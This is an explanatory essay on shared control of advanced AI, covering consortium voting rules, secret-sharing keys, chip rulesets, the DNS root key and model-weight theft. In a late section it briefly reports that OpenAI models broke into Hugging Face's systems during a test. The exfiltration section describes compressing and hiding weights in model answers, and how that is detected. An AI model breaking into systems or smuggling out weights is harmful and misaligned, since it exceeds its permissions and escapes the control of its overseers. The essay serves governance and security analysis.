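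Urenco became a successful business that still supplies power stations around the world, but it failed to keep its centrifuge designs secret. In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took a job with a Dutch engineering firm that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 he spent 16 days at the enrichment plant in Almelo, translating German centrifuge designs. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with copied designs and knowledge of the suppliers, and went on to lead the programme that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bombs. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

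The three vetoes did not stop Khan, because he never requested a transfer that could be vetoed. They bound the governments and the company, but he had access to the designs as a contractor's employee. When France later bought centrifuges based on Urenco's technology, the supplier installed them as sealed "black boxes" so that the French operator could run them without learning how to make them. Secure enclaves are similarly supposed to let an operator run a model without being able to copy its weights.

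Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company founded in 1973, shows how little influence a minority stake can give. Influence depended on shareholding, and French interests held more than half the shares. Iran lent about $1 billion for the plant and in 1975 acquired 40% of a company that owned 25% of Eurodif, which gave it an indirect 10% stake. It also had a contract for 10% of the output.

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government cancelled its nuclear contracts and stopped paying. It later changed its mind and asked for the uranium, but France refused. The two countries argued over Iran's loan to France until 1991, when France agreed to repay it. Iran kept its shares but never received any enriched uranium, and France kept the enrichment technology to itself. The plant, in France, ran until 2012. Iranian officials have cited the episode ever since as a reason not to rely on foreign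 suppliers.

### CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has the most equal voting of the four. Members pay in proportion to national income, but each has one vote on the council. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget and has one vote, the same as Estonia. A simple majority settles most matters, but choosing the director-general requires two-thirds of the members, and admitting a new member requires all of them.

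CERN, whose member states have equal votes, has worked well since 1954. Physicists there found the Higgs boson in 2012, using a machine that no European country would have built alone. But CERN has hardly any secrets for its members to fight over, because its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Equal votes are also easier to accept when losing a vote means losing some money and having an experiment delayed. An AI consortium would have to guard its results from most of the world, as the uranium enrichment company Urenco does.

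### A member with 40% of the votes

Weighted votes can give a member much more power to block than to act. Suppose a consortium has five members with these shares:

| Member | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| A | 40% |
| B | 20% |
| C | 15% |
| D | 15% |
| E | 10% |

Ordinary decisions need more than 50% of the votes, and major ones, such as releasing a new model, need at least 65%. A can't pass either kind alone. To pass a major decision, it needs at least 25% from the others. Any two of them can supply that, since even the smallest pairs (C with E, or D with E) have 25%.

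Member A has 40% of the vote, and the other four members have 60% between them. A major decision needs 65%, so the four cannot pass one without A. A is the only member with a veto. If B refuses, the remaining members still have 80%. If B and C both refuse, the remaining members have exactly 65% and the measure passes. Blocking a measure that A supports takes three of the four smaller members.

The smaller members' vote shares are also a poor guide to their power. B has twice as many votes as E, but they have equal power on major decisions, because A needs any two other members to pass one. B's extra votes matter only for ordinary decisions, where A and B together have a majority but A and E have exactly half.

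A's veto depends on a margin of five percentage points. If major decisions needed 60% of the vote, the other four members could pass them without A. The Intelsat agreement that capped the American share at 40% prevented any single member from blocking important measures by giving the board two ways to pass them. A measure could pass with two-thirds of the weighted votes, which the United States could block at 40%, or with the support of all but three governors, however few votes the supporters represented.

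### Proposals for AI

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the most sweeping version, a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. It would begin by building provably safe models no stronger than existing ones, and would stop whenever it couldn't prove the next step safe.

In January 2026, Forethought published a more detailed plan, Intelsat for AGI, which it described as closer to work in progress than a finished proposal. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Some of these countries provide essential parts of the chip supply chain, which gives them bargaining power.

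*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and private companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, proposes a partnership that excludes both the United States and China. Mid-sized economies would pool their chips, researchers and data so that they needn't depend on either country.

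*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project that the US government runs alone, although the project's internal checks are more precisely specified than those in any of the international plans.

| Project | Members | Votes | Custody of the weights | Developers outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state may join, but only selected researchers take part | No rule | One secure site, or a network of fewer than ten labs | Illegal above a computing limit |
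| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; other states and companies can buy shares | US 52%; major decisions need two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders | Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights | Members need approval for large training runs; states that don't comply lose AI trade |
| Mid-sized economies | States other than the US and China | No rule; member states oversee appointed managers | Left to the founders | No restrictions |
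| US-led partnership | US, allies and companies | The US decides after consulting allies | US data centres, with possible licensed copies in allied countries | The newest chips go to the partnership first |
| US government project | US only | Expert board, with a supermajority for major steps | The project's own data centres | Assumes development is already centralised |

The proposals set very different computing limits. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations outside the consortium. GPT-4, released the same year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ by Belfield's figures, or 20 times the limit, so the ban would have covered models already on sale. Forethought's limit of 10²⁷ is a thousand times higher than Hausenloy's. Members could exceed it with the consortium's approval and under supervision to check that the new model couldn't do much to automate AI research.

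Forethought's proposal would give the United States 52% of the votes so that it will agree to join, which would let it control ordinary decisions. For major decisions, the United States would also need the support of five of the other eight founders, so any four of those eight could block one. Major decisions include the choice of developer, the rules the AI must follow, and the release of a model or its weights.

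The requirement for two-thirds of the votes protects the allies less than it seems to. The United States holds 52% of the shares, the other founders hold 15% between them, and 10% is set aside for countries that follow the rules. The remaining 23% is for sale, including to companies, whose shares carry no votes. If companies bought all of it, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to pass the two-thirds mark alone. The allies' protection would then depend on a separate requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree, which Forethought's summary includes but its draft treaty leaves out. Negotiators for the smaller founders should insist that the treaty include it.

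Under Forethought's proposal for an international AGI project, six of the nine founding states would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model weights, and the leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. Forethought wants these controls in case the United States, which would host half of the data centres, tries to take them over once the project has built AGI. A country hosting a data centre could still copy the weights after the first decryption, or disconnect a switch that relied on an outside signal.

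Belfield would let allies use the model over the internet, or would send the weights to licensed organisations in each country. Belfield compares this with shipping low-enriched uranium to power stations under inspection. The plan is riskier than the comparison suggests, because weights, unlike fuel, can be copied and aren't used up.

The plan for mid-sized economies gives its members a veto only over their own model. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They argue that a group of mid-sized economies could still compete because it could afford a leading training run, which they expect to cost $6.6 billion in 2028. They also acknowledge that most of the chips would come from American companies. The United States would have no vote in the partnership, but it could stop the partnership from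 growing by refusing to sell it chips.

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal makes stopping much easier than going ahead. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once through a designated colleague, and so could the president. A longer halt would need approval from progressively more senior people, to prevent an employee from sabotaging the project with repeated halts. To proceed, the project would need approval from a supermajority of a board of technical experts with legal powers granted by Congress. The board would vote before training, after the main stage of training, before internal use, and each time the model got access to new systems. If the board had five members and required two-thirds, four would have to agree and any two could block the project.

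### Would a consortium be more legitimate?

Supporters say that decisions affecting all of humanity shouldn't belong to one company or one country. Belfield ranks a company project, a national project and an allied project on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, resistance to misuse and avoiding an adversarial race. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, but one reason for them is persuasive. Rivals would have less reason to fear a surprise attack using AI, because a leader planning one would have to win over the allies in secret.

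That works only if the allies can refuse. In Belfield's partnership the United States makes the decisions. An ally that objects can complain or leave, but if it leaves, the United States still has the data centres. Britain was in a similar position in the Manhattan Project. In 1943 the United States promised not to use the atomic bomb without British consent, which Britain gave in July 1945. The following year Congress cut off nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had sent many of its best scientists to the project.

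Sharing the benefits could also make a consortium more acceptable. Forethought would divide half of the reserved 10% equally among the countries that follow the rules and half by population. If every country qualified, India would receive a little under 1% of the project, and a country the size of Estonia about 0.03%. Since AGI might be worth more than today's entire economy, even these shares could be very valuable. But Iran's experience with Eurodif suggests that a shareholder without a key might never be paid.

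Most of humanity would live in the excluded countries. The nine founders in Forethought's plan have roughly 9% of the world's population. Forethought calls this unrepresentative and unjust, but argues that a small group may be the only alternative to one country deciding everything. Its plan would invite China to join as an ordinary member. Belfield thinks the risk of espionage rules China out, but would give it evidence about the size and timing of training runs so that it could check for secret ones. Neither proposal gives China a veto. A government that believed its survival was at stake would probably keep building its own systems, and the consortium would then be racing against it.

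### Deadlock, delay and capture

The most common objection is that a committee of governments would be too slow. Belfield considers three voting systems (unanimity, equal votes, and votes weighted by contribution) and concludes that each risks either gridlock or the United States being outvoted. NATO's planned Multilateral Force faced the same choice and was never deployed. Forethought lists bureaucracy among its main worries, since a slow project could fall behind rivals or make dangerous mistakes.

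Supporters point to Intelsat, which went from an American law to a signed agreement in two years by negotiating with a few allies and postponing the hardest arguments. Its 60-day rule also shows that a consortium can limit how long members can obstruct a decision. However, no country risked losing a war if a satellite launched late, and the United States was so far ahead that its partners had little choice. Forethought acknowledges that the military stakes are higher with AI and that allies who control parts of the chip supply may hold out for better terms.

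If members can't agree that a new model is safe, the resulting deadlock rightly prevents them from training it. Deadlock becomes dangerous when somebody outside the consortium continues development, or when a system that is already running needs a repair. A consortium could therefore require broad agreement to train or release a model but let a small group stop one or fix a security flaw. This is roughly how Hastings-Woodhouse's board would work. Emergency repairs would need tight limits, or a member could pass off a larger change as a repair.

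Capture is the more serious objection. In its work on coups, Forethought warns that a single AI project would be a single point of failure. Governments and armies would all depend on the project's systems, so a hidden loyalty planted in its AI would spread everywhere those systems were used. Outsiders would struggle to find it because the project would know more than anyone else about how to hide loyalties. If there were several developers at about the same level, each one's AI could help check the others'.

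A consortium of governments might also absorb the countries best placed to resist it. According to *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, other states could restrain one country's project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. If those states join the project, it gains their power and faces fewer outside opponents. The case for a consortium depends on how independent its members are. Nine governments that check each other are safer than one, but if they all come to rely on the same leader, they may be worse than three competing companies.

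Forethought suggests keeping as much as possible outside the central project. Several organisations could have licences to adapt and sell its models, and legislatures, courts and allied governments could oversee it. That would spread power more widely but also give more people access to the weights.

Security creates a similar conflict. Every new member brings more staff who might be spies. The best-known spy in the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs, was a British citizen who came with Britain's scientists. Belfield would keep the data centres in the United States and let American agencies guard them. This is probably the best way to keep out thieves, but it gives the strongest member physical possession of everything, which is the danger that a shared key is supposed to prevent.

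### One government's veto

No international AI consortium exists as of December 2026, but the United States has already used a veto on its own. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that both interventions came in the same few weeks that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a call for regulation. In October an analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

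Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote that same month that outsiders can usually warn an AI laboratory or publish their concerns but can't stop it. The American government is the exception, since it needed nobody else's agreement to block the models or to let them back. Anthropic's foreign customers and their governments had no vote on either decision. Abecassis and colleagues had warned mid-sized economies about this kind of dependence roughly seven months earlier.

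The veto is narrower than a consortium's would be. Blocking a release doesn't by itself block internal use or further training. The veto also applies only to companies that the United States can regulate, so it can slow American developers without slowing Chinese ones.

By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed principles for legislation. They include access for outside evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

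### Limits agreed among laboratories

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the laboratories would agree on the limits and would need adequate safeguards before each increase in capability.

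OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a way to measure the steps. Before a model learns to answer questions, it learns to predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. A better model might reach 6. Laboratories could agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

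Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures for pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, and offered to work on shared measures. But he objected to relying on loss alone because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Laboratories could game a limit on loss, or respond to it by putting more effort into reinforcement learning, and their models would keep improving while their measured loss stayed the same.

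Kaplan and OpenAI disagree about the measure, but neither proposes shared keys. Under Pachocki's plan, each laboratory would promise to respect the limits. A company that changed its mind could train its next model without anyone else's signature, and the others couldn't stop it. A laboratory has more reason to keep such a promise if it can see that its rivals are keeping theirs, so exchanging figures is useful even without enforcement.

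Another difference is that the limits would restrict how capable a model is, while shared keys restrict who can use or change it. A chief executive could respect every limit and still secretly redirect a permitted model, and five governments holding the shared keys could all approve a model that was far too dangerous to build.

A consortium could require its members' signatures before a model passes an agreed limit. The limit would have to use a measure that the developer couldn't manipulate. Counting operations on the chips themselves would have one advantage over measuring loss, because the count would also include the computing used for reinforcement learning.

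## Changing the keyholders, the threshold and the rules

Whoever controls the list of keyholders or the threshold controls the scheme, whatever rules the consortium has negotiated for everyday decisions. Suppose five states hold keys to a model and running it takes four signatures, but any three states can admit a new member. Three allies who can't get a fourth signature could admit a friendly sixth state and use its signature. If three could also expel a member, they could replace whoever objected.

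The same is true of rules built into chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes an update process in which a valid update can change who approves later updates and how many approvals those updates need. A state that carelessly signs one update might permanently lose its say over later ones. But a fixed list of approvers would also fail in time, because people die, governments fall and thieves steal keys.

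### Refreshing and moving a secret

If a key stays the same for years, a thief has time to collect its shares. Suppose five keyholders share a key with a threshold of three, and each has a 5% chance per year of losing its share to the same thief, independently of the others. After ten years the thief has about a 32% chance of having at least three shares.

In 1995 the cryptographer Amir Herzberg and colleagues proposed proactive secret sharing, in which the keyholders regularly replace their shares without changing the secret. The thief then has to steal three shares between one refresh and the next. With a yearly refresh, the ten-year risk in this example falls to about 1.2%.

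The method builds on Shamir's scheme. In the earlier example, the secret was 7, the line was 7 + 5x, and the three shares, modulo 17, were 12, 0 and 5. To refresh them, each keyholder picks a random line that passes through zero and gives every keyholder one point on it. If the lines are 2x, 6x and x, their sum is 9x, so the keyholders add 9, 18 and 27 to their shares and get 4, 1 and 15 modulo 17. These lie on the line 7 + 14x, so the secret is still 7. A thief who stole the first keyholder's share before the refresh and the third's after it would combine 12 with 15 and get 2 instead of 7.

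Resharing moves the secret to a new group, which can have a different size and threshold. Enough of the old keyholders each split their own share among the new ones, as if the share were itself a secret. Suppose the first and third keyholders, whose original shares are 12 and 5, use the lines 12 + x and 5 + 2x. The first new keyholder receives 13 and 7, and multiplies them by 10 and 8, the same numbers that would rebuild the secret from the old shares. This gives 130 + 56 = 186, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 17, so the new share is 16. The second and third new keyholders get 8 and 0 in the same way. The new shares lie on the line 7 + 9x, so the secret is still 7, although nobody has calculated it. To raise the threshold to three, the old keyholders would use parabolas instead of lines.

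Resharing a key takes no more keyholders than rebuilding it. Any three holders of a 3-of-5 key can therefore pass it to a group of their own choosing, even if their charter requires four votes to change the membership.

Old shares are also a problem because neither method changes the key, so enough old shares from the same period can still decrypt the weights. With a 3-of-5 key, at least three keyholders have to destroy their old shares, leaving at most two, and the others have to trust that they did.

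The new group can re-encrypt the weights with a fresh key, preferably inside a secure enclave, because the weights must be decrypted first. The old shares can't open the new file, but they can still open any copy of the old file that somebody kept.

### Updating the rules on chips

Signing keys are easier to retire than decryption keys, because machines can stop accepting their signatures. Changing who signs a chip's ruleset is therefore more practical than changing who holds a key that decrypts a model's weights.

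Aarne and Petrie propose a basic arrangement for chips with guarantee processors. A small set of approvers, probably major states or blocs, would all have to sign any change to the ruleset. Each update would expire after a set period, such as three months, and the chip would lock if its owner hadn't installed a newer one by then. If the approvers couldn't agree on a new update, a majority of them could extend the current one.

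Unanimity protects against abuse, but it also blocks every restriction until the approver least worried about the risk accepts it. A larger group is more likely to include someone who never will. Updates expire because an owner could otherwise keep an old, looser ruleset forever. The first versions might last only a month, so that the approvers could fix bugs quickly.

Without the option to extend, any approver could shut down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. It might refuse even if it had no objection to the new rules, to win a concession on something else as the deadline approached. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips would have even less reason to sign. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might want to keep this veto because they believe AI development could affect everyone's survival and should need every major party's consent. They think the veto would be more workable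 if it covered only chips for AI research, while chips that run finished models could fall back on basic rules.

Making extensions easy also makes cheating easier. Suppose all five approvers learn of a new danger and sign a stricter ruleset, but one of them secretly signs an extension of the old one. If one signature is enough, that approver can keep using the old rules in some of its data centres, where the chips can't detect that a newer ruleset exists. If an extension takes three signatures, cheating requires three conspirators, but any three approvers can also block an honest extension. If it takes four, cheating requires four conspirators, but any two approvers can shut everything down by refusing to sign.

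Chips that reject earlier versions could also attest to the version they are running. A cheating state might then claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit when they were in a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures in sequence. A processor that had signed ruleset 42 for April to June would not extend ruleset 41 over the same months. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The processor would also have to resist tampering by the state that holds it, which has a strong motive and plenty of time.

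Replacing unanimity with a k-of-n vote would prevent a single state from blocking updates, but the others could then collude against it. They might slow down a type of chip used mainly by that state, or threaten to do so until it shared its technology. Aarne and Petrie say that a state needs n−k votes to protect itself, but it needs one more. Under a 4-of-5 rule, if a state with one vote refuses, the other four votes are still enough to pass the ruleset. Major states would probably insist on enough votes to block. A good argument against giving them that many is that the power to overrule one state could stop it from dominating the rest. States might agree to go without blocking votes if none of them could predict which one the others would overrule.

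Deadlock and collusion would both do less harm if chips with an expired update, instead of locking, fell back on the baseline ruleset, which always allows some basic work. A state that disliked a new ruleset could refuse it and run its chips under the baseline. But a state at the frontier of AI is unlikely to accept being limited to basic work indefinitely.

A ratchet would let the rules become looser but never stricter. In the simplest version, rulesets don't expire, so owners install an update only if it gives them more freedom, and they needn't fear that a later one will force their chips to report on them. Aarne and Petrie imagine using a ratchet after a serious AI accident. The first ruleset would ban all computations above a moderate size, and later ones would add exceptions for work that had proved safe. A ratchet would be a mistake if the first ruleset were permissive, because the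 approvers could never tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger. Even if the first ruleset were strict, they couldn't lower the computing limit as training methods improved.

### The internet's root key

The internet already has a shared signing key of this kind. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers, and digital signatures let software check that nobody has altered the answers. These signatures form a chain that ends in a single root key. ICANN, a non-profit organisation in California, is responsible for the key, and its affiliate PTI operates it as part of a set of functions called IANA.

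Using the root key takes three of seven outside volunteers called Crypto Officers. They help use it to sign a second key, which Verisign uses to sign the list of top-level domains. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the officers to come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, PTI or Verisign. Each officer has the physical key to a deposit box containing a smart card, and three cards activate the device that holds the root key. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy publishes, so security depends on who can open the boxes. Seven other volunteers hold shares of the key that decrypts the backup, and it takes five of them to rebuild that key.

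To reach the device, the officers also need an administrator, a witness and two controllers who open the safes. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) puts the chance of finding enough dishonest people in all these roles at less than one in a million, if 5% of people are dishonest. That calculation treats people as independent, but the administrator, witness and controllers all work for ICANN or its affiliate. If their employer ordered all four to cooperate, the only remaining protection would be the officers, who are outsiders. At the same 5% rate, the chance that at least three of the seven officers are dishonest is about 0.4%.

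The outsiders help control how ICANN uses the key, but not the rules. A committee must approve every policy change, and the 2020 practice statement describes the committee's members as representatives of ICANN and PTI. The committee alone decides which amendments to that statement are important enough to need public notice, and it can make urgent security changes immediately. The operator also keeps the list of officers. Under these rules, ICANN and its affiliate could therefore abolish the three-of-seven requirement without the consent of any of the seven. In practice, ICANN and its affiliate publish their policies, and network operators around the world who objected could stop trusting the key.

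Replacing the root key takes years because resolvers, the servers that look up addresses for users, must first be updated to trust the new one. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the operator published the current key on 11 January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically wait 30 days before trusting a new key that the old one has signed, which gives the operator time to notice a false key. ICANN wrote that more than 95% of the resolvers that report such data had adopted the new key by July 2026.

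The new key took over on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports ICANN's announcement that the change went as planned, although ICANN was still assessing reports of problems on some systems. The operator is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027, and its policy requires it to destroy every copy of the old private key.

Earlier replacements ran late. ICANN slides published by NOG.fi, a group of Finnish network operators, show that the first moved from 2017 to 2018 because adoption data were unclear. The pandemic then delayed the second, and the operator abandoned a key made in 2023 because the hardware was at the end of its life. A change of signatories on AI chips would need a similar overlap between old and new keys, because any chip that missed the change would reject every later ruleset.

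Routine use of the key can also go wrong. On 11 February 2020, the day before a signing ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff found that a fault had cut off access to one of the safes. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) told participants that the ceremony might move to a replica of the facility in Virginia. Instead, a locksmith drilled into the safe. According to APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a participant's account, the job was supposed to take a few hours but took two days. The ceremony went ahead on 15 February. The delay did little harm because each ceremony normally produces three months of signatures.

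The pandemic was a harder test. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reports that four of the outside volunteers sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN and PTI staff, who acted as their surrogates at the ceremony on 23 April. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures because nobody knew when the next proper one could take place (The Register, 2020). The committee had amended the policy on 7 April to allow the extra signatures.

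When ICANN raised the idea of using the cards without their holders, Myasoedov objected on a public mailing list that this would "shatter confidence" in the outside representatives. For one ceremony, ICANN's side held everything that the rules normally keep apart. Unlike in a takeover, the volunteers had agreed to this. But staff had also considered drilling open the deposit boxes, which suggests that the boxes could delay the building's operator but not stop it.

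### A veto that protects itself

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, shows how an amendment rule can make one member's power permanent. Members' votes depend mostly on their quotas, which are their financial contributions, and the United States has about 16.5% of the votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, but changing the quotas or the Fund's founding treaty needs 85%. The other members together have about 83.5%, so they can't make either change without the United States.

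Any share above 15% is enough for this veto. For the United States to lose it, the other members' votes would have to grow by about 12% while its own stayed the same. But a general change in quotas also needs 85%, so the United States would have to vote for it. Members also kept the veto in place in the 1970s, when the American share was slipping below 20%, by raising the threshold for amending the treaty from the original 80% of the votes to 85%.

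In December 2010 the IMF's governors approved a reform that gave China and other emerging economies more votes. It couldn't take full effect without US approval, which Congress did not give until December 2015. The United States kept its veto under the new voting shares.

Intelsat's founders avoided this trap by making their first agreement temporary, and the American share later fell. An AI consortium could likewise give its founding shares an expiry date, so that a dominant member would have to negotiate to keep its position. The charter would also need a rule for failed negotiations, for example that existing AI systems may keep running but nobody may train a new one.

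### Questions for a charter

Any charter should specify who replaces a keyholder, and how quickly. If two seats in a 3-of-5 scheme are empty, the remaining three keyholders must all agree, so each has a veto. For the root key, IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names twelve backups, and the operator checks once a year that every holder of a recovery share still has it. Letting an AI developer choose successors in the same way is risky, because after enough retirements it would have picked all of its own overseers.

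A keyholder can also disappear, or come under new control while keeping its name. If two companies that hold keys merge, one board controls two votes. When the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, Russia took over the Soviet permanent seat and veto on the UN Security Council by writing to the secretary-general, without a vote or an amendment to the UN Charter. The other members accepted this, but the keyholders of an AI system might not accept a successor. The AI system's charter should specify who inherits a key and when two keys count as one.

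Somebody also has to decide whether a keyholder has been bribed, coerced or overthrown, and the other keyholders could abuse that power to remove an uncooperative member. One safeguard is to count a suspended keyholder as a refusal. Under a 4-of-5 rule, the four remaining keyholders would then all have to agree, so suspending an opponent would not bring anyone closer to the threshold. Deadlock would become more likely, which is a good reason to make suspensions expire after a fixed time.

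Emergency powers are safer if the members agree on them in advance. ICANN's committee amended its policy about two weeks before the ceremony that needed the change. An AI charter could list the permitted actions, such as stopping a system or extending the current rules for a week, and make each power expire automatically. It should never let anyone use an emergency to change the list of keyholders.

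Changing the rules should take more signatures than using the system, because one bad amendment affects every later decision. If three of five keyholders can run a model, changing who holds the keys might take four. Changing that four-signature requirement would also take four.

Hardware can enforce the higher threshold for changes to a chip's ruleset. An ordinary secret-shared key lacks this protection because any three holders can reshare it. The group would have to keep the shares in devices that require four signatures to reshare them, or set the threshold at four for everything. Requiring all five signatures would give each keyholder a permanent veto, like the one the United States has at the IMF. A 4-of-5 rule with a waiting period, like the 30 days before resolvers trust a new root key, would at least give the fifth keyholder time to object before the change took effect.

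## Copying, leaking and publishing jointly held weights

A charter's voting rules cover only the copies of a model that the keyholders control. Suppose five states share the key to a model, and running it takes four signatures. Anyone who moves a complete, decrypted copy to computers outside the scheme can run it without any signatures. The states can still refuse to run their own copies, but that doesn't stop someone who has the outside copy from running it.

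### How a copy gets out

A thief can avoid having to break the encryption by copying decrypted weights from a server. A company with many customers keeps the weights on many servers, and may have more copies in test systems and backups. If there are 50 copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance that at least one is stolen that year is about 39%. Deleting unneeded copies therefore reduces the risk with little effort.

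A keyholder that hosts an approved job can keep the decrypted weights unless an enclave prevents it.

A keyholder could also publish the weights. This gives away its advantage, so a state that wants to dominate the others would rather keep a secret copy. Publication makes more sense for a keyholder that expects the others to expel it, or one that believes nobody should control the model. A keyholder with a complete copy could also threaten to publish it in a negotiation, to get concessions that it could not win with its share of the votes.

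### Limits on outgoing data

Model weights are large, which gives defenders some time. A trillion weights at one byte each come to 8 trillion bits. The table shows how long a thief would take to send them at different speeds, with and without first compressing them to a tenth of their size.

| Limit on outgoing data | Full size | Compressed tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
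| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9 days |

Slowing a transfer helps only if somebody is watching for it. If monitoring has a 1% chance each day of catching the thief, it has a 61% chance over 93 days but only about 9% over nine days.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that compression could cut the time needed to transfer stolen weights from months to days. A thief can accept much heavier compression than an ordinary user, because the thief can repair the model afterwards with some extra training. The main experiments used two small models, and the larger one lost noticeably more of its ability, though it also got less of this training. Training a model to resist compression made only a modest difference.

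A limit also has to cover every route out. Ten servers that are each allowed to send 1 megabit per second can together move the whole model in nine days. Network limits don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, and a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte.

In May 2025, Anthropic described its own limits as preliminary. It hoped to eventually set them so low that even an intruder who had taken over much of its network would struggle to get the weights out unnoticed. Setting the limits had already forced the company to work out where its data was going.

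The limit can't be zero on a server that answers customers. One megabit per second allows only about 11 gigabytes a day, but a service that sends a terabyte of answers a day needs an average of 93 megabits per second. At that rate, an intruder who can hide the weights inside the answers could copy out the entire model in a day.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to detect an intruder smuggling out weights by hiding them in a model's answers. Language models choose words partly at random, but a starting number called a seed determines all the random choices. A separate computer takes a random sample of past answers and reruns their prompts with the same seeds. An answer that hasn't been tampered with should come out almost identical, apart from small differences caused by rounding. An intruder who wants to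 avoid detection can hide data only in those differences.

In a test on a model with 30 billion weights, this method left less than 0.5% of the outgoing traffic usable for hidden data. If a service sends a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of one. If the thief could compress the weights tenfold, it would take about 20 days. The method assumes that the checking computer and the logs can be trusted, and that the thief has no other way to get the weights out, such as carrying off a disk.

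If leaking a model's weights takes a year, the theft may not be worth finishing, because by then the stolen model might be no better than one anyone can download for free. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), models with freely downloadable weights were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

These defences suit a company worried about intruders better than keyholders worried about one another, because the state that runs the data centre can raise the limit. The other keyholders would need equipment that the host can't change alone to enforce it. They might also want to rerun the answers themselves, but the checking computer needs the weights too, so giving each keyholder such a computer would create more copies to protect.

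### Known leaks

In February 2023 Meta offered its Llama model to researchers, whom it approved case by case, according to CyberScoop. Someone soon posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote in a letter to Meta (U.S. Senate, 2023) that the full model was on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, within days of the announcement. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. This matters because any researcher who downloaded the weights could release them without anyone else's approval, which is a 1-of-n threshold.

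The second leak also began with a customer or partner who had legitimate access. On about 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The model was a compressed, watermarked version of an old Mistral model. Mensch didn't ask for its removal and suggested only that the poster might credit Mistral.

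Both leaks are well documented because the leakers published the files. A state that stole weights and kept quiet might leave no public trace, so the known cases are weak evidence of how often theft succeeds.

Other recent incidents are easy to confuse with lost weights. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks's *AISN #78* (2026). The intrusion was serious, but a model can attack another company without its own weights being moved. In September US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models on a large scale by collecting the models' answers, which doesn't require the weights, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

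### When one partner publishes

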